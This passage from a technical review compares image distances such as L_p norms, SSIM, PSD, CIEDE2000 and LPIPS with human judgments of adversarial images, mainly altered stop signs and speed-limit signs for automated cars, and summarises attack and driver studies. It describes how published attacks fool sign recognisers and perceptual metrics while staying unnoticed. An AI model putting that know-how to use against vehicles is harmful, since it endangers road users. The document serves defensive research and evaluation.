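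## Other image distances, and reasons to keep L_p norms

An L_p norm depends only on how much each pixel value changed. Other distances also depend on where the changes are, the image content behind them or how people see colour. Common ones in work on adversarial images are SSIM, PSD, CIEDE2000 and LPIPS.

### SSIM and ASS

Zhou Wang and colleagues introduced SSIM, or structural similarity, in 2004. A program slides a small window across the original and the altered image and compares the two patches, x and y, inside it:

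SSIM(x, y) = [(2μ_x μ_y + C₁)(2σ_xy + C₂)] / [(μ_x² + μ_y² + C₁)(σ_x² + σ_y² + C₂)]

Here μ is the mean of a patch and σ² is its variance. The covariance σ_xy is high when the two patches get lighter and darker in the same places. The constants C₁ and C₂, usually 6.5 and 58.5 for values from 0 to 255, prevent division by zero. The score for the whole image is the average over all window positions, and identical images score 1. Average structural similarity (ASS) is the mean SSIM over a set of altered images, each compared with its original. Ma and colleagues compare ASS with drivers' reactions.

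Unlike a norm, SSIM depends on how the changes are arranged. Brightening a plain grey image from level 128 to 132 gives an SSIM of 0.9995, because both versions are equally flat. One-pixel stripes, alternately 4 levels lighter and darker, have the same norm as the brightening for every p but give an SSIM of about 0.79. SSIM also reflects masking, so the score rises to 0.99 when the same stripes lie over an unrelated texture with a standard deviation of 30 levels.

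However, the formula has no term for viewing distance. With a window 11 pixels wide, stripes 30 pixels wide score about 0.95, which counts as a smaller change than the one-pixel stripes. From far enough away, an observer sees only the wide stripes. Mantiuk found that SSIM gives too much weight to fine detail, and this is an example.

### PSD on flat and textured patches

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2018) introduced perturbation sensitivity distance (PSD) in *Towards Imperceptible and Robust Adversarial Example Attacks against Neural Networks*. They illustrated it with a photograph of a room in which they changed ten pixels by the same amount. The changes are hard to find on an untidy desk but easy to see on a black bag on the floor.

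PSD divides the change to each pixel, δ_i, by the standard deviation SD_i of the 3 by 3 patch around that pixel in the original image, and adds up the results:

PSD = Σ |δ_i| / SD_i.

The table applies this to two patches whose central pixels each change by 4 levels. Each patch has three pixels at each value shown.

| | Nearly flat patch | Textured patch |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel values | 127, 128, 129 | 98, 128, 158 |
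| Standard deviation | 0.82 | 24.5 |
| L_1, L_2 or L_∞ norm of the change | 4 | 4 |
| PSD of the change | 4.9 | 0.16 |

PSD is thirty times larger on the nearly flat patch, which may be too large a difference. In the masking formula given earlier, the effect of a small change falls with the 0.6 power of background contrast, so thirty times the contrast would reduce the effect only about eightfold.

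PSD is undefined on a perfectly flat patch, because the standard deviation there is zero. Luo and colleagues avoid the problem in their attack, which ranks pixels by how much a change helps to fool the classifier, multiplied by the standard deviation, so pixels in flat areas score zero. But anyone who uses PSD to measure someone else's attack on a clean digital image of a stop sign, with its flat red and white areas, has to decide how to handle the zero, and the result may depend heavily on that decision.

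PSD also treats edges as texture. A patch on the border between a white letter and the red background has a large standard deviation, so a change there adds little to the total even if it alters the letter's shape. Where the texture is uniform, PSD is L_1 multiplied by a constant, so it has the same problems as L_1 with scattered and widespread changes. Luo and colleagues also don't provide a preset limit for PSD, and leave users to choose one based on the image.

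### CIEDE2000

CIEDE2000 measures the difference between two colours. It describes each by its lightness L′, its chroma C′ (how far it is from grey) and its hue. Under standard conditions the difference is

ΔE = √[(ΔL′/S_L)² + (ΔC′/S_C)² + (ΔH′/S_H)² + R_T (ΔC′/S_C)(ΔH′/S_H)].

ΔL′, ΔC′ and ΔH′ are the differences in lightness, chroma and hue. The S factors adjust for people being more sensitive to differences between some colours than between others, and R_T is a correction that matters mainly for blues. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, Granger and colleagues, 2020), people generally cannot see a difference below 1, need to look closely to see one between 1 and 2, and see one between 2 and 10 at a glance.

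| Change to a mid-grey pixel at (128, 128, 128) | L_∞ | L_2 | CIEDE2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, green and blue all rise by 8 | 8 | 13.9 | 2.9 |
| Only green rises by 8 | 8 | 8 | 6.8 |
| Only blue rises by 8 | 8 | 8 | 4.5 |

L_2 is largest for the slight brightening, but CIEDE2000 is more than twice as large for the green tint as for the brightening. CIEDE2000 corrects the norms' equal weighting of red, green and blue. Rony and colleagues compare whole images by accumulating the differences over all pixels, which again leaves out arrangement and texture. The guide values also suit areas of uniform colour better than noise, where the eye blends neighbouring pixels.

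### LPIPS

LPIPS, learned perceptual image patch similarity, comes from Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. It compares what happens inside an image classifier when the two images pass through it. Each layer of the network produces a list of numbers, called features, for each location in the image. The calculation rescales every such list to a length of 1, then divides by the square root of the number of locations so that large layers do not dominate. If φ(x) is the combined list for image x, then

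LPIPS(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂.

The final step is an ordinary L_2 norm, applied to features instead of pixels. Zhang and colleagues also weighted the features, using weights fitted to human judgments. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) uses the version above, which omits those weights, to limit how much an attack can change an image.

LPIPS can in principle reflect arrangement, texture and colour together, because its features respond to patterns spread over many pixels. But nobody designed these features to model the eye, so only comparisons with people can show how well the distance works.

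### Ratings of adversarial images

Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, tested norms and other measures on images from real attacks. They cropped twelve photographs to 299 by 299 pixels and ran six attacks on each at five strengths, producing 360 altered images. Eighteen people in a laboratory with controlled lighting saw each one beside its original and rated the damage from 1 (very annoying) to 5 (imperceptible).

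The researchers then compared the average ratings with the three usual norms and fifteen other measures. They calculated a rank correlation, which tests only whether a measure puts the images in the same order as the ratings, and a linear correlation after fitting a curve. The table gives the size of each correlation for seven of the measures.

| Measure | Rank correlation | Linear correlation after fitting |
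|---|---|---|
| MAD (most apparent distortion) | 0.973 | 0.977 |
| PSNR | 0.958 | 0.962 |
| L_2 | 0.958 | 0.914 |
| VSI (visual saliency index) | 0.955 | 0.876 |
| SSIM | 0.939 | 0.936 |
| L_0 | 0.915 | 0.885 |
| L_∞ | 0.645 | 0.517 |

Fezza and colleagues conclude that L_p norms are unsuitable for these images and that the other measures are a solid alternative. Their figures support this for L_∞, which came last by a wide margin, but not for L_2. Of the fifteen alternatives, only MAD has a higher rank correlation than L_2, and PSNR ties with it.

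The tie is inevitable because PSNR depends only on the L_2 norm when all the images are the same size. The gap between their linear correlations must therefore come from how well the fitted curve suited each scale, not from PSNR containing more information about what people see.

The test conditions also favoured L_2. The images ranged from apparently perfect to badly damaged, and one attack's highest setting allowed changes larger than the whole range of pixel values. Almost any measure of total noise will separate such extremes. All six attacks also compute noise from the network's gradient, so the ratings do not show how well L_2 would compare noise with a shifted picture or a sticker.

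L_∞ did better than L_2 in Sen and colleagues' experiment, where some patterns changed a single value and others the whole photograph. Which norm does better depends on the kinds of change tested, so one good correlation is not enough to justify using a norm for all attacks.

### Choosing the closer patch

Zhang and colleagues collected 484,000 human judgments, mostly by showing people a small image patch and two distorted copies and asking which copy was closer to the original. The distortions included noise, blur, shifts, compression and the output of image-processing networks. People can choose which aspect of similarity to attend to in this task, so the researchers also showed pairs of patches for one second each and asked whether they were the same.

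Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, report how often several measures agree with people about which copy is closer to the original. They give scores for all 36,344 sets in the validation data and for the 12,227 in which everyone chose the same copy. *Evaluating Perceptual Distance Models by Fitting Binomial Distributions to Two-Alternative Forced Choice* (2024) explains that DISTS, a later network-based measure, also compares textures using averages over the image.

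| Measure | All sets | Unanimous sets |
|---|---|---|
| L_2 | 63.2 per cent | 79.7 per cent |
| SSIM | 63.1 per cent | 80.8 per cent |
| LPIPS, using the network AlexNet | 69.8 per cent | 92.4 per cent |
| LPIPS, using the network VGG | 68.1 per cent | 89.8 per cent |
| DISTS | 68.9 per cent | 91.3 per cent |

Guessing would score 50 per cent, but no measure could score 100 per cent across all sets, because the five people who judged each set often disagreed. A measure can agree with at most 60 per cent of them on a three-to-two split and 80 per cent on a four-to-one split. About two-thirds of the sets were split, so the highest possible overall score is between 73 and 87 per cent. On the unanimous sets, which allow a clearer comparison, L_2 gets about 20 per cent wrong and LPIPS with AlexNet about 8 per cent. SSIM is hardly better than L_2.

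Image distances computed from the features of more accurate classifiers sometimes matched people's judgments less well, according to a 2022 result discussed in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023).

LPIPS can rank cases in the right order and still give inaccurate values, which matters to anyone setting a perturbation budget. *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (2021) used LPIPS in place of human judges to match images reconstructed from a network's features with one of two pictures. Across five networks, people made the expected match in 98.7, 96.0, 82.0, 38.8 and 0.2 per cent of cases, while LPIPS did so in 91.8, 87.3, 54.1, 4.0 and 0 per cent.

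### Budgets measured in LPIPS

Laidlaw and colleagues replace the norm in the attacker's problem with LPIPS, so an adversarial image must satisfy LPIPS(x, x₀) ≤ ε. They call the set of changes this allows the attacker to make the neural perceptual threat model. They develop two attacks for it. PPGD adapts PGD to LPIPS, and LPA subtracts a penalty from the attacker's score when the distance exceeds ε.

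They tested the distance on Amazon Mechanical Turk with about 14,000 judgments of 2,800 image pairs. Participants saw a photograph and a copy, either altered or identical, in random order, for one second each with a quarter-second blank in between, and said whether the two were the same. Participants called 4.1 per cent of identical pairs different. The table shows how often they called altered pairs different at three limits for each attack. The recolouring attack changes an image's colours systematically.

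| Attack and unit of its limit | Small limit | Medium limit | Large limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| L_∞, in levels | 2: 7 per cent | 4: 11 per cent | 8: 39 per cent |
| L_2, in levels | 600: 8 per cent | 1,200: 12 per cent | 2,400: 51 per cent |
| Recolouring, on its own scale | 0.03: 14 per cent | 0.06: 42 per cent | 0.12: 75 per cent |
| PPGD, in LPIPS | 0.25: 7 per cent | 0.5: 9 per cent | 1: 25 per cent |
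| LPA, in LPIPS | 0.25: 14 per cent | 0.5: 27 per cent | 1: 45 per cent |

Across seven kinds of attack, average LPIPS distance, computed with AlexNet, had a correlation of 0.94 with these percentages, higher than that of L_2 or SSIM. This is the best evidence for LPIPS here, because the attacks included spatial distortion and recolouring as well as noise. But the correlation uses averages for each attack, so it is weaker evidence about individual images.

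The two LPIPS attacks also differed in visibility under the same LPIPS limit. At a limit of 0.5, people called 27 per cent of LPA's pairs different, but only 9 per cent of PPGD's. PPGD's images may have stayed further below the limit, which would explain some of the gap. Still, a defender who adopts the limit of 0.5 cannot assume that every change within it is imperceptible.

The LPIPS budget did help with training. Laidlaw and colleagues trained classifiers on images from a faster version of LPA, then tested them against five other attacks, including L_∞, L_2 and recolouring, at the medium limits. The best LPIPS-trained network withstood all five attacks on 32.5 per cent of images, compared with 12.3 per cent after L_2 training and 0.5 per cent after L_∞ training.

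The same network had broader protection but was less accurate than the L_∞-trained one on unaltered images (72.6 versus 81.7 per cent) and against L_∞ attacks alone (45.0 versus 55.7 per cent). LPA itself still reduced its accuracy to 2.4 per cent.

### Misleading a learned distance

A distance computed by a neural network can itself be vulnerable to adversarial attacks, the weakness it is supposed to help repair. To test this, Ghildyal and Liu took the image sets from Zhang and colleagues' data on which people had agreed unanimously, and added noise to the copy that people had found closer to the original. The attack succeeded if the measure then rated the other copy as closer.

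With PGD, they limited the noise to 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about 3.8 levels on the usual 0–255 scale. The percentages below cover only sets in which the measure agreed with people before the attack.

| Measure | Rankings reversed by PGD | Rankings reversed by changing one pixel |
|---|---|---|
| L_2 | 24 per cent | 43 per cent |
| SSIM | 54 per cent | 18 per cent |
| LPIPS, AlexNet | 78 per cent | 82 per cent |
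| LPIPS, VGG | 88 per cent | 66 per cent |
| DISTS | 21 per cent | 67 per cent |

L_2 holds up fairly well under PGD because, by the triangle inequality, adding noise of length t changes an image's L_2 distance from the original by at most t. The noise can therefore reverse the ranking of two copies only if their distances from the original were already nearly equal. LPIPS has no comparably tight limit in terms of pixel changes, and noise with a root mean square of only 1.3 levels on average reversed most of its rankings.

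Ghildyal and Liu checked that the noise was imperceptible by looking at the images and reporting the root mean square error, a rescaled L_2 distance. They did not ask participants to choose again after altering the copies. Noise close to 3.8 levels might be visible on a smooth patch, since observers noticed FGSM noise on the panda at about 4 levels. But such faint noise is unlikely to make people reverse a unanimous choice between two visibly distorted copies.

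These results suggest that an LPIPS budget would lead to type I mismatches, because changes that people hardly see can produce a large distance and exceed the limit. Ghildyal and Liu also show the reverse, adding noise to the worse copy so that it measures as closer. An attacker could do this to keep a more visible change within the budget.

A measure can agree with people and also resist attack, as DISTS shows under PGD. ST-LPIPS, which the same researchers designed to tolerate small shifts, looked even more promising at first. They made 2,726 images to mislead ordinary LPIPS, combining small spatial distortions with 20 steps of PGD, and tried them on other measures. Before the attack, the AlexNet version of ST-LPIPS agreed with people 91 per cent of the time, against 77 per cent for L_2, and the images reversed similar shares of the two measures' correct rankings (13 per cent for ST-LPIPS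 and 12 per cent for L_2). But the apparent strength of ST-LPIPS depended on the attack targeting a different measure. When the researchers aimed PGD directly at ST-LPIPS, using another set of images at 64 by 64 pixels, they reversed 82 per cent of its correct rankings, compared with 14 per cent for L_2.

### The case for norm budgets

Anyone with the two image files can check that no value changed by more than 8 levels, and everyone will get the same answer. An LPIPS limit means little without the name of the network used to compute it, because distances from AlexNet tend to be about twice those from ResNet-50. Results also depend on the numerical method. Laidlaw and colleagues tried two ways of bringing an image back inside the same LPIPS limit, and a classifier's accuracy against PPGD was 45.2 per cent with one method and 28.7 per cent with the other.

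Norms also make attacks simpler and faster to compute. With an L_∞ limit, PGD needs only gradient signs and clipping, whereas PPGD has to solve a system of equations at every step and then search for an image within the limit. But the faster version of LPA makes training with LPIPS nearly as quick as ordinary adversarial training, and Rony and colleagues developed a general attack that works with L_1, L_2, CIEDE2000, LPIPS and SSIM. Convenience is therefore a weaker reason to use norms than it was when FGSM appeared.

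Formal guarantees are a stronger reason to keep L_p norms, because they cover perturbations that no attack has produced. An L_2 guarantee from randomised smoothing also covers a smaller L_∞ budget, because changing n values by at most ε each gives an L_2 length of at most ε√n. For a photograph with 268,203 values, a guarantee up to an L_2 length of 255 levels covers every perturbation that changes no value by more than about half a level. This budget is tiny, but the guarantee is exact. The set of images within an LPIPS limit has a less simple shape, so proving anything about all of them is much harder.

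The best argument for L_p norms is that robustness within a small limit is a minimum requirement for a classifier. At an L_∞ limit of 2 levels, participants in Laidlaw and colleagues' study called 7 per cent of altered pairs different, not much above the 4.1 per cent for identical pairs. A classifier that changes its answer because of noise that faint has made a mistake under any reasonable theory of vision.

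This argument needs only premise 2 of the security argument, that people do not notice changes inside the budget. The premise is plausible when the budget is low enough, but it fails at 8 levels, where participants called 39 per cent of altered pairs different. A researcher could still defend 8 levels by saying that people can recognise the object, as Goodfellow and colleagues did for their budget on handwritten digits, but could not call the noise imperceptible.

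Accepting the minimum-requirement argument means giving up premise 3, that people notice everything outside the budget, and with it the conclusion that a robust classifier is safe from unnoticed attacks. For example, the L_∞-trained network classified 55.7 per cent of images correctly under L_∞ attacks of 4 levels, but only 4.6 per cent under small spatial distortions that participants detected 17 per cent of the time.

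Researchers can therefore use a norm budget to support claims about how a classifier behaves within a precisely defined set of images, and to compare defences fairly on that set, but not to establish that one kind of attack is stealthier than another. For road signs, stealth is usually the comparison that matters, because someone designing an attack and choosing between a sticker and a shadow is not trying to minimise the norm of either.

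## Altered road signs in pictures, videos and driving simulators

Researchers have shown people altered road signs in photographs, videos and simulators, usually to find out whether the signs look natural or whether people trust a car to read them. They have seldom compared people's answers with a measure of image distance. Engineers choosing signs to print for a test drive made one early remark about norms.

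### Choosing signs for a test track

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis and colleagues (2019) tried to mislead the sign-reading system of a production car without access to its software. They generated about 1,500 altered speed limit signs and photographed them on a television screen from various angles, 7 to 15 metres away. About 100 of the signs misled a test classifier in more than 90 per cent of the usable photographs. The researchers hand-picked some of these, printed them at full size and drove past them at 30 to 70 kilometres per hour. About 40 per cent of the printed signs fooled the car.

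The engineers remarked that L_1 and L_2 did not reflect how visible the alterations were, so they judged the signs by eye. They based this remark on what they saw while choosing this set, not on a controlled study. The paper reports no ratings from other observers and no figures showing how far off the norms were. Because the engineers knew what the unaltered signs looked like, they could judge whether a change was visible to someone looking for it, but not whether a passing driver would notice it.

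L_2 distance can fail to predict what people notice partly because it doesn't account for how they perceive colour. Morgulis and colleagues point out that a small red circle on a white background stands out, while a similar light grey circle may be imperceptible, even though the red one can have the smaller L_2 norm. For example, lowering a white pixel's green and blue values by 20 levels turns it pale pink, an L_2 change of 28.3, while lowering all three colours by 20 levels turns it pale grey, a change of 34.6. Under CIEDE2000, a formula for perceived colour difference, the pink differs from white by about 9.0 and the grey by about 4.1.

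Pink also looks out of place on the white face of a speed limit sign, so the researchers added a penalty that kept their alterations grey, which people might take for wear or sun damage. This makes an alteration look more ordinary but doesn't necessarily make it smaller.

### Damage that looks natural

In *Adversarial Wear and Tear*, Irshad, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator on 4,529 pictures of damaged and undamaged signs, then searched for cracks, rust, fading and dirt that would make a classifier misread a sign. They call this attack AdvWT.

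Thirty-two people rated how natural the pictures looked, from 1 (highly unrealistic) to 5 (highly realistic). They saw ten groups of pictures, each containing a real sign and signs altered by AdvWT, by a laser beam and by ShadowAttack. They had unlimited time and did not know which method had produced which picture. The last column of the table comes from a separate analysis in the same paper, which counts the pixels that changed by more than a fixed amount.

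| Picture | Mean naturalness (standard deviation) | Share of pixels altered |
|---|---|---|
| Real sign | 4.17 (1.13) | None |
| AdvWT | 3.66 (1.26) | 35.1 per cent |
| Laser beam | 2.17 (1.23) | 26.6 per cent |
| ShadowAttack | 1.66 (1.03) | 27.0 per cent |

AdvWT altered about 30 per cent more of the picture than either of the other attacks, but people found it much more natural. The number of altered pixels resembles L_0, so an L_0 budget would favour the two less natural-looking attacks. Irshad and colleagues do not make this comparison, and three attacks are too few to establish a general relationship. The pixel counts and the judgements of naturalness may also have come from different pictures.

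The ratings of the four kinds of picture differed by far more than chance would explain (Friedman test, χ² = 72.33, p = 1.35 × 10⁻¹⁵). If the test used one ranking per participant, the highest possible χ² was 96, so participants agreed quite closely (72.33/96 = 0.75, where 1 means that everyone ranked the four kinds in the same order). The test does not show which pairs differ, so the half-point gap between AdvWT and real signs may have been due to chance.

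ShadowAttack came last, although its designers meant the dark patch to pass for an ordinary shadow. Irshad and colleagues say that its patches often have simpler outlines than real shadows. The setting may matter too, because a cropped picture of a sign seldom shows anything that could cast a shadow, such as a tree or a lamp post.

The researchers also use SSIM, measured against the clean sign, as a proxy for realism. SSIM fell as they made the damage more severe, and averaged about 0.78 on one set of signs and 0.75 on the other. But a real sign after twenty years in the rain would also have a low SSIM compared with the same sign when new, and people would still recognize it as real. SSIM therefore measures how much the sign has changed, while the participants judged whether the result looked like a sign they might find on a street.

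Comparing altered signs with other damaged signs comes closer to what participants judged. Irshad and colleagues did this with CLIP-FID, which uses a neural network's features to measure how far one collection of pictures is from another, without comparing each altered picture with its original. The AdvWT signs had a distance of 25.5 from a collection of real damaged signs, compared with 37.0 for signs altered only in colour. But participants did not rate the recoloured signs, so the study cannot show whether CLIP-FID predicts how natural people find the signs.

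The trade magazine Automotive Testing Technology International reported in September 2026 that the AdvWT pictures scored close to real damaged signs. The paper describes the comparison pictures only as real signs. If those signs were undamaged, the gap in ratings may partly reflect how people react to damage.

A sign with a perfect naturalness score could be conspicuous. A badly rusted stop sign, for example, can look entirely real and still catch a driver's eye. Among the five meanings of "imperceptible", the ratings bear on whether a sign is unsuspicious, but they provide little evidence of whether it would go unnoticed on the road.

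### Pictures that only a car reads as signs

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DiffSign, a method that makes a car detect a sign where people should see something else, rather than hiding a real sign's meaning from the car. An image generator produces a picture, such as a sign-like shape with a ghost or a panda on it, which an attacker could put on a billboard or the back of a vehicle. In drives past printed examples, the recognition systems of two commercial cars identified the pictures as signs 97 per cent of the time.

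The researchers showed 121 people pictures from DiffSign and from earlier attacks. They asked whether each image contained a real sign of the relevant kind, and whether the image was likely to appear in daily life. Two of the earlier attacks, SIB and FTE, use computed pixel patterns. A third, NDD, uses an image generator, and the researchers tested it with and without the word "STOP".

| Picture | Saw a real sign of that kind | Thought it likely in daily life |
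|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sign | 90 per cent | Not reported |
| DiffSign | 21 per cent | 41 per cent |
| SIB | 21 per cent | 12 per cent |
| NDD without "STOP" | 26 per cent | 18 per cent |
| NDD with "STOP" | 68 per cent | 63 per cent |
| FTE | Not reported | 14 per cent |

People were equally unlikely to take DiffSign and SIB pictures for real signs, but more than three times as many thought the DiffSign pictures likely to appear in daily life. A picture can therefore look ordinary without looking like the sign that the car detects. For DiffSign, 41 per cent of answers called the picture likely to appear in daily life and only 21 per cent called it a real sign, so if the same people answered both questions about each picture, at least 20 per cent of the time they must have found it ordinary but not a real sign.

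The study describes DiffSign as stealthy, but 59 per cent of participants did not think its pictures were likely to appear in daily life. The figure for FTE is harder to reconcile with its designers' description of some versions as imperceptible. The question was about the whole image, so some participants may have been reacting to a computer-generated look, which would matter less once someone had printed the picture and put it on a wall.

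Nobody compared the answers to the DiffSign survey with an image distance. A picture generated from a written description may have no original for a norm to compare it with. DiffSign can also start from a picture of a real sign, in which case a norm could measure the change, but the survey did not ask people how much the picture had changed.

A second survey, of 100 people, shows which changes to a stop sign most affect recognition. Ma, Wang and colleagues generated pictures of the sign with one feature missing and recorded how often people and a detector still recognised it as a stop sign.

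| Missing feature | People recognised a stop sign | Detector recognised a stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 35 per cent | 62 per cent |
| Colour | 28 per cent | 69 per cent |
| Text | 19 per cent | 82 per cent |
| Pattern | 37 per cent | 71 per cent |
| All four | 16 per cent | 54 per cent |

Removing the text reduced people's recognition almost as much as removing everything, but affected the detector least. The word "STOP" matters far more to a reader than an equal area of red paint, and L_p norms don't measure this difference. The researchers made only three pictures for each missing feature, so the smaller differences in the table may depend on the particular pictures.

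### What people expect a car to read

In 2022, Garcia and colleagues showed people a stop sign with a visible adversarial alteration and found that participants overestimated how well an AI system would classify it. Because the study used only one sign and one attack, it could not show whether people would expect the car to perform better when the alteration was harder to see.

Garcia, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Human Perception of AI Capabilities at Classifying Perturbed Roadway Signs*, used 88 pictures of road signs. They started with two pictures of each of 11 types of sign and added three altered versions of every picture: one with almost invisible PGD noise, one with a visible alteration from a physical attack, and one with its pixels scrambled to make the sign hard to recognise.

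Participants saw every picture in two blocks. In one, they rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that the picture showed, for example, a stop sign. In the other, they rated how strongly they agreed that current AI technology would classify it as one. The researchers recruited 230 people online and analysed the answers of 166, excluding the others for lacking a driving licence, failing attention checks or apparently using software to complete the survey.

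The table combines people's ratings of their own ability and the AI's. The last column shows each difference from the original divided by the typical spread of the ratings, calculated from the published means and standard deviations.

| Version | Mean rating | Standardised drop from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.16 | – |
| PGD noise | 6.16 | 0.00 |
| Physical attack | 6.15 | 0.01 |
| Scrambled pixels | 2.54 | 2.9 |

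Participants rated the visibly altered signs almost exactly as they rated the originals. Garcia and colleagues had expected people to overestimate the AI more when the alteration was nearly invisible, but found no such difference. Across all pictures, participants rated their own ability slightly higher than the AI's (5.33 compared with 5.18, a standardised difference of about 0.2). This gap did not vary reliably between the versions (p = 0.341), so the results give no evidence that a visible alteration made people doubt the AI more than they doubted themselves.

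The paper reports effect sizes as partial eta squared, the share of variation that a factor explains after setting the other factors aside. It was below 0.01 for the difference between people and AI, and 0.01 for the version of the picture. The second figure looks far too small, given that scrambling lowered the ratings by more than three and a half points. The analysis adjusted for how important to safety participants considered each sign, which probably changed what the figure measures, so the raw means are easier to interpret. The published degrees of freedom suggest that the analysis counted each person's answers about 11 signs as 11 separate observations, which would make the small difference between people and AI look more certain than it is.

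The importance of the sign had a larger effect, with a partial eta squared of 0.12. People gave higher ratings, both for themselves and for the AI, to signs they considered more important to safety, perhaps because they know these signs better. But if drivers also expect a car to take more care over important signs, they misunderstand how a classifier works and may watch the car less closely when an error would do the most harm.

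People who trusted AI more for driving also tended to rate its ability to read signs more highly. The correlation was modest (0.28), so general trust explains only a small part of the differences between people's ratings.

The researchers never asked participants whether a picture had been altered, so someone could have spotted every sticker and still agreed that the picture showed a stop sign. The researchers also did not compare the ratings with an image distance. Participants gave 176 nearly identical ratings in a survey that took about 55 minutes on average, so some may have stopped looking closely, though their low ratings for scrambled signs show that they were still paying some attention.

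Garcia and colleagues describe the ratings of about 6 for the AI as overestimates, because earlier work on the physical attack had reported that the altered signs fooled a classifier every time. But the survey asked about "current AI technology" in general, and systems differ. Even after careful selection, only about 40 per cent of the printed signs on the Negev track fooled the production car. Participants were probably too confident, but how much too confident depends on which system would read the signs.

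### An overshot stop sign on video

Zhang, Chen and Xiong (2023), in *Human Drivers' Situation Awareness of Autonomous Driving Under Physical-world Attacks*, used still pictures and video in a study of 100 car owners in the United States. Each person first saw pictures of a normal and an altered stop sign, and of a clean road and one with an adversarial dirty patch. As in the study by Garcia and colleagues, participants rated what they and an AI system would recognise. They also rated how safely a human and an AI would drive in each situation.

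Participants rated the altered pictures much lower than the normal ones. The published test result implies a partial eta squared of about 0.77, although this combines the stop sign with the road. The result may differ from Garcia and colleagues' because of the choice of attack, or because of the dirty patch, since the road question asked whether the picture showed the lane lines clearly. Participants in neither study said directly whether they thought someone had tampered with the scene.

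Each participant then watched one of two videos, about 11 seconds long, of a simulated automated car. Fifty-seven people saw the car fail to recognise an altered stop sign and overshoot it near the intersection. The others saw the dirty patch make the car swerve into an oncoming truck. The researchers asked participants what had happened and what information the car should have given its driver.

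Of the 57 people who watched the stop-sign video, 54 wrote that the car or the AI had stopped at the sign. Only three mentioned that someone had maliciously altered it. All 57 had rated a still picture of an altered stop sign a few minutes earlier, so they had a better chance of spotting the alteration than most drivers would. When asked what information the car should give, 25 gave answers suggesting that they did not understand why a driver would need to take over, even though the question mentioned a stop-sign violation.

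More than three people may have seen the alteration. The researchers asked an open question about what happened, and someone who saw strange marks on the sign might have left them out as irrelevant. Zhang, Chen and Xiong acknowledge this, and add that the sign's size, angle and distance in the video may have hidden the marks. They did not measure where people looked, or compare the answers with any mathematical distance between the original and altered images.

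The dirty-road video shows the opposite pattern. Of its 43 viewers, 24 mentioned the condition of the road, but several mistook the patch for ice or water, so they saw the cause of the accident without recognising it as an attack. Viewers of this video were also more willing to take over than viewers of the stop-sign video, but they answered after watching a crash, so their answers cannot show whether they would have taken over in time to prevent it.

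### Seeing, understanding and acting in time

To stay safe, a driver must notice that a sign is altered, understand that the car may misread it, and act before reaching it. Ratings of naturalness bear on the first step, and the work by Garcia and colleagues bears mainly on the second. Studies that use only pictures and videos cannot test the third, because participants have no car to control.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 80 per cent of drivers see that a sign has been altered, 30 per cent of those drivers realise that the car may misread it, and 70 per cent of those who realise this brake in time. Only 17 per cent of drivers would then prevent the error this way. If the attacker made the alteration half as likely to be seen, the figure would fall to about 8 per cent. In this example, even an image distance that perfectly predicted who would see the alteration would poorly predict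 who would brake in time.

Drivers who see nothing wrong with the sign may still notice that the car is not slowing down, and act. If a car travelling at 30 miles per hour normally brakes at 3 metres per second squared, it has to start braking about 30 metres before a stop sign. A driver who brakes hard needs about 13 metres, as in the earlier viewing-distance example. If the car fails to brake at 30 metres, the driver therefore has about 17 metres, or 1.3 seconds, to notice and press the pedal.

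In a work-in-progress study, Li, Dai and Xiong tested two object detectors against three physical attacks in CARLA, a driving simulator, without human participants. None of the attacks had a high success rate in moving tests that took the rest of the driving system into account. But the detectors sometimes failed at the distance where human drivers would expect the car to brake, and the researchers conclude that future tests should include drivers.

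Li, Gao and colleagues presented a driving-simulator study as a poster in 2025. Participants used automated driving at SAE Level 3. The researchers varied how reliable the system was for each driver, and divided drivers into groups that faced different attacks, with or without explanations from the system. They studied the drivers' awareness of the situation and how the drivers took over from the system.

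The results are preliminary. Explanations seemed to improve awareness more for some attacks than for others, but the poster's abstract includes no sample size, effect sizes, takeover figures or comparison with image distances. If the finding holds, explanations from the car can change a driver's awareness even when the attack stays the same. An image distance cannot reflect this, because the pixels do not change.

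*METADV* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform that could support larger experiments of this kind. MetAdv connects a driving simulator to a cockpit or a real vehicle, and includes 23 digital and 10 physical attacks. It can record a driver's brain activity and eye movements, and when the driver takes over. The three-page paper demonstrates the system but reports no results from drivers.

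Liu and colleagues suggest judging how robust a driving system is by comparing how often drivers take over. Takeovers alone could be misleading, because a driver who doesn't notice that the car has misread a stop sign won't take over, and the car will look more robust than it is. Tracking eye movements would help separate drivers who never looked at the sign from those who looked and did nothing, but drivers would still have to say whether they saw the alteration and what they expected the car to do.

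## The Avara virtual-reality driving experiment

Ma and colleagues built Avara, a driving simulation for a virtual-reality headset, to see how drivers react when an automated car misreads an altered stop sign. They tested whether four image distances (L_1, L_2, ASS and PSD) predicted those reactions, and concluded that the distances do not accurately reflect what drivers perceive. No other published study seems to have compared image distances with people's behaviour in a moving car, real or simulated.

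### Three intersections

The driver sits in a virtual car on a four-lane suburban road with no other traffic. The car drives itself at 13.4 metres per second (30 miles per hour) through three intersections, each with a stop sign. The first sign is normal, the second is dirty with something like mud or paint, and the third is adversarial. The car stops at the first two and drives through the third. A script controls the car on the assumption that every attack succeeds, so the car doesn't read the signs.

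The driver can take over at any time by pressing buttons on a hand-held controller. Ma and colleagues left out a steering wheel and pedals to keep the equipment below $2,000, compared with $250,000 or more for the professional simulator they mention.

Two pilot studies informed the design of the drive. In the first, the adversarial sign came second. Many participants expressed surprise when the car failed to stop there, and they were more cautious at the next intersection. The researchers therefore moved the adversarial sign to the end.

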